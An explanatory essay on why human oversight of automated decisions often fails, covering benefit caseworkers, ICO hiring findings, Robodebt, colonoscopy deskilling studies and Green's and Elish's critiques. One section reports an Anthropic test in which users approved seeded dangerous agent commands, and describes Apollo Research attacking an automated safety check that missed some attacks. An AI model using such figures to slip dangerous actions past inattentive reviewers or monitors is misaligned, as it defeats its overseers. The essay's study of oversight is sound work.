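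Review times are just as ambiguous. If the necessary checks take about five minutes and a caseworker spends ten seconds on each claim, she can't have done them. But a file may stay open for 20 minutes because the caseworker is at lunch, and an expert may need only two minutes to find a duplicate wage entry. If the agency rewards long reviews, staff will leave files open.

These figures can still help a supervisor choose whose work to examine. If a caseworker overrides 3% of flags, or her median review time suddenly falls from six minutes to one, a supervisor should read a sample of her files and test her on cases with known answers. She may have stopped checking, or the agency may have doubled her caseload.

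## What a trained user still needs: time, authority and independent skill

Even a well-trained caseworker will stop honest people's payments if her agency gives her too little time per claim or her manager reverses her decisions to override the score. She also needs access to facts the score didn't use, and she has to be able to judge a claim without the score.

### Time per case

The first three checks on a flagged claim take our caseworker about five minutes, and the record takes another two. At seven minutes per claim, she can complete eight an hour. If the agency expects $r$ claims an hour, the checks take $t$ minutes and the record takes $w$ minutes, the share of claims that she can check is

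$$s = \frac{60/r - w}{t}$$

| Claims expected per hour | Minutes per claim | Share she can check | Unchecked, of 135 flagged claims | Honest claimants among the unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.5 | All | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 5 | 60% | 54 | 38 |
| 20 | 3 | 20% | 108 | 76 |
| 30 | 2 | None | 135 | 95 |

The last column assumes that she can't tell in advance which flags are wrong. At 20 claims an hour, following the flag on every unchecked claim would stop payments to 76 honest people. Paying all the unchecked claims instead would let 32 frauds through, which the agency considers much less harmful. An agency that can't give its caseworkers more time should therefore tell them to pay any claim they haven't checked.

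The agency could also send caseworkers fewer flags. At 20 claims an hour, the 135 flagged claims take six and three quarter hours, and the 27 that the caseworker manages to check contain about eight frauds. If the agency raised the score's cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7, it would flag only 60 claims, containing 28 frauds, and she could check them all in seven hours. The agency would miss the 12 frauds that score between 0.5 and 0.69, but it's hard to imagine a training course achieving as much in the same working time.

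Recruiters have the same problem on a larger scale. For *Recruitment rewired* (2026), the ICO, the British regulator, spoke to more than 30 employers about their automated hiring tools. Most thought their tools only supported decisions. But according to its chapter *Meaningful human involvement*, hiring managers with many applications were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In one case study, a manager has been trained to review every score but still concentrates on the candidates marked green and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated decisions. The employers took part voluntarily and the ICO didn't audit them, so the findings don't show how common this is.

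An example in the ICO's *Key findings* describes a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 roles. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would take 833 hours, or more than two weeks for ten recruiters. The ICO lets employers choose between real human involvement in every decision and automated decisions with the legal safeguards. Teaching recruiters about automation bias won't give them more time, so a company that won't pay for the 833 hours should choose automated decisions with the safeguards.

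### Approving an agent's actions

AI agents can ask for approval far more often than a fraud-scoring system flags a case. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for approval before running a command, which may mean hundreds of prompts a day. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

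A test with seeded errors gives better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on programming tasks, knowing that they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in one of the prompts, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The share who refused was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers presumably knew as much about dangerous commands at the end of a session as at the beginning, so the fall looks like a loss of attention, which more instruction would not fix.

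Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. Developers may therefore catch more than these percentages suggest, but a catch rate this low is still alarming.

Users seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. Some of these rejections may just mean that the user wanted something else. Still, it makes sense to ask people for a few decisions they can think about rather than hundreds.

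People don't approve each command more carefully as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. This isn't necessarily negligence, because experienced users also interrupt the agent more often when something seems unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes this increase in interruptions as small.

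### Authority to disagree

A user who finds an error still has to be free to act on it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) describes how, from 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers were allowed to change a person's group, but they had too much work and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

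Targets can have the same effect as a ban. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax data with the income benefit claimants reported, and sent them debt notices when the two differed. Employees were supposed to review the notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review because management rewarded quantity more than accuracy.

Staff may also put their employer's interests first without being told to. The EDPS cites a 2025 experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received advice from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from an AI that was not. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair advice than the unfair advice, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

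The danger for our caseworker is that her manager will penalise correct decisions that turn out badly. Even if 24 of the 115 flagged claims that she and her colleagues pay are fraudulent, every payment may still have been right under the agency's threshold. But if the manager counts all 24 against them, they will soon block more claims, whatever they learned on the course.

An agency can check whether its staff have authority in practice by following up a sample of overrides. It should look at how many were reversed by a supervisor, whether the supervisor cited a fact that justified the reversal, and whether caseworkers who frequently override the AI get worse appraisals for decisions that were reasonable at the time.

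### Information the system did not use

The caseworker could recognise the doubled wages only because she had a payslip and could phone the employer. The child-welfare workers who corrected some of a faulty tool's scores could likewise look up the correct family history.

In one of the ICO's examples, a recruiter can look at candidates' CVs and interview answers as well as the tool's scores. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement if the recruiter weighs all of this material for every candidate. This is a legal judgement, and it doesn't show that the recruiter picks better candidates.

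Getting information also takes time. In the record of the doubled wages, the caseworker decided 25 minutes after her first view. If the agency counts that claim the same as one she settles in seven minutes, it penalises her for making the call.

Her advantage will also shrink if the next version of the score uses payslips, because reading them herself will then help only when the software misreads one. She will still be able to phone the employer or ask the claimant to explain, so the agency should protect time for both when it introduces the new version.

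### Skill without the system

A user who can't do the task alone has no independent judgment to compare with the output and can't take over when the system fails. The best-known evidence that people lose this ability by using AI comes from colonoscopy. Doctors performing colonoscopies look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer, and hospitals judge these doctors by the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

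Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began to use AI for some examinations in late 2021. They compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The same 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, did the examinations in both periods. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, though the true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

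The researchers can't be sure that AI caused the decline. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. The patients may have differed in ways that the researchers couldn't adjust for. The doctors may also have hurried, so the decline could reflect less time rather than less skill. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to settle this. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, lower than their earlier rate without it. This could be because the doctors had lost skill or because the patients had fewer adenomas.

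Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it's unclear whether the later patients who went without AI were randomly assigned. Advanced adenomas matter more for cancer, and the number found per examination hardly changed.

A newer trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the examinations with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

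| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed reliably from its rate before. But for the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows for a fall to about 23%, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The two results may also both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary.

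This evidence is too weak to show that caseworkers will forget how to judge a claim, but practicing without the score takes little time. A caseworker already gets some practice when she enters her own view before seeing the flag. The agency can also have her decide 20 closed claims without the score every few months. If her accuracy falls, she needs more practice without the score.

The problem is harder with new staff, because they may never learn to do the job without the score. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while using AI, but the researchers detected no lasting gain. An agency could reasonably have new caseworkers learn on unscored claims first.

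### The case against relying on trained users

Some critics argue that oversight by users is the wrong safeguard, even if training improves it. In 2022 Ben Green, an American scholar of government technology, surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. He also argued that such policies legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can point to the person overseeing the system instead of showing that it works.

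Robodebt illustrates his second point. The scheme spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year, so someone who had worked for six months and then claimed benefits could appear to have earned money while claiming. An employee who checked that the software had done this calculation correctly would still have approved a false debt, because the rule itself was wrong. Only someone with the authority to change the rule could fix that.

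Green's remedy is an institutional review in which an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for a particular decision, and show evidence that the planned oversight works, before adopting it. The public would have a say in whether the agency goes ahead. Our agency could start by testing caseworkers with the score, caseworkers without it and the score alone on the same closed claims. If caseworkers do no better with the score than without it, training them to use it is a poor investment. The EDPS describes a related proposal by Johann Laux, under which overseers would also serve fixed terms so that they don't become too close to the provider. Results from tests of how well oversight performs would be published.

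Green's argument is strongest against agencies that rely on oversight alone. He does not propose removing users, and they can still be useful. Although a review before launch can reject a bad rule, it can't discover that an employer reported one person's wages twice.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish objects that when an automated system fails, the person supervising it takes the blame despite having had little control. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone", because they shield the system and the organisation behind it from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show. US accident investigators criticised her distraction but also found, as the EDPS reports, that Uber's design had not done enough to make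 sure she was supervising the car. Prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber.

Training can make this worse. If a caseworker wrongly stops a payment, her agency can produce a certificate showing that it taught her about automation bias, along with override records that name her. The agency should therefore record how many claims she had that day with each decision. It should also begin any investigation with the working conditions, as the EDPS recommends for oversight failures in general. If she had three minutes for a task that takes seven, whoever set that target should be held responsible.

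The last objection is that review adds little once a system outperforms the reviewer. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and missed 116. The testers had refused only six of those 116, so if they had reviewed every command that passed the check, they would have caught about 5% of its misses.

However, those testers saw a long run of mostly harmless commands and had little reason to care, which would make anyone a poor reviewer. The result is a good argument against asking people to approve every command, but a weaker one against giving them a narrower role. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. It also had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spend two weeks attacking the automated check. After Anthropic strengthened the check, it missed 7% of these artificial attacks, down from 12%. Attacking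 the check is also a form of human oversight, and probably a better use of expert time than approving commands.

A benefits agency could give its caseworkers a similarly narrow role, with time to investigate the highest-scoring claims and those that claimants contest. It could check samples of the rest. The EDPS warns that sampling finds errors only after they have done harm, and that people outside the sample may get no help. A random sample can also miss a group. If 100 of 1,000 claimants are self-employed, a sample of 50 will include only about five of them, so the agency should draw a separate sample from each group it worries about.

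### When to train and when to change something else

An agency can find out what its caseworkers lack by giving them comparable sets of case files with planted errors under different conditions. If they catch 16 of 20 errors without a time limit but only 8 of 20 at their normal pace, they have the skill and need more time. If they find the errors but follow the system's flag anyway, the agency should look at its targets and appraisals. If even the best caseworkers can't find an error with unlimited time, the file lacks the necessary information or the system needs repair. Training is the obvious remedy when some caseworkers catch the errors and others with the same files and time don't.

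| Decision | What stands in the way | Best remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A flagged claim with a full file and enough time | Finding and weighing the evidence | Training, with practice on closed claims |
| A diagnosis that the doctor can also make alone | Judging when the AI is wrong | Training, with regular work without AI |
| Rejecting most of 10,000 job applicants | Time | More staff, or automated decisions with safeguards |
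| Approving hundreds of an agent's commands | Attention | An automated check, with people approving plans and high-stakes steps |
| A flagged claim from a self-employed person | A known fault in the score | No flags for self-employed people until the provider fixes the score |
| A debt calculated by a false rule | The rule | A new rule |
| Taking over a self-driving car within seconds | Attention and reaction time | A system that can stop safely by itself |

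If trainers can describe an error precisely enough to teach it, a programmer can often write a check for it. Software can check every claim for identical wage entries, whereas a caseworker trained to look for them will miss some when she is busy. The agency should teach her about such faults only until it has fixed them. It should spend the rest of her training on evidence that no simple rule covers, such as whether a claimant's explanation for a second job fits the documents.
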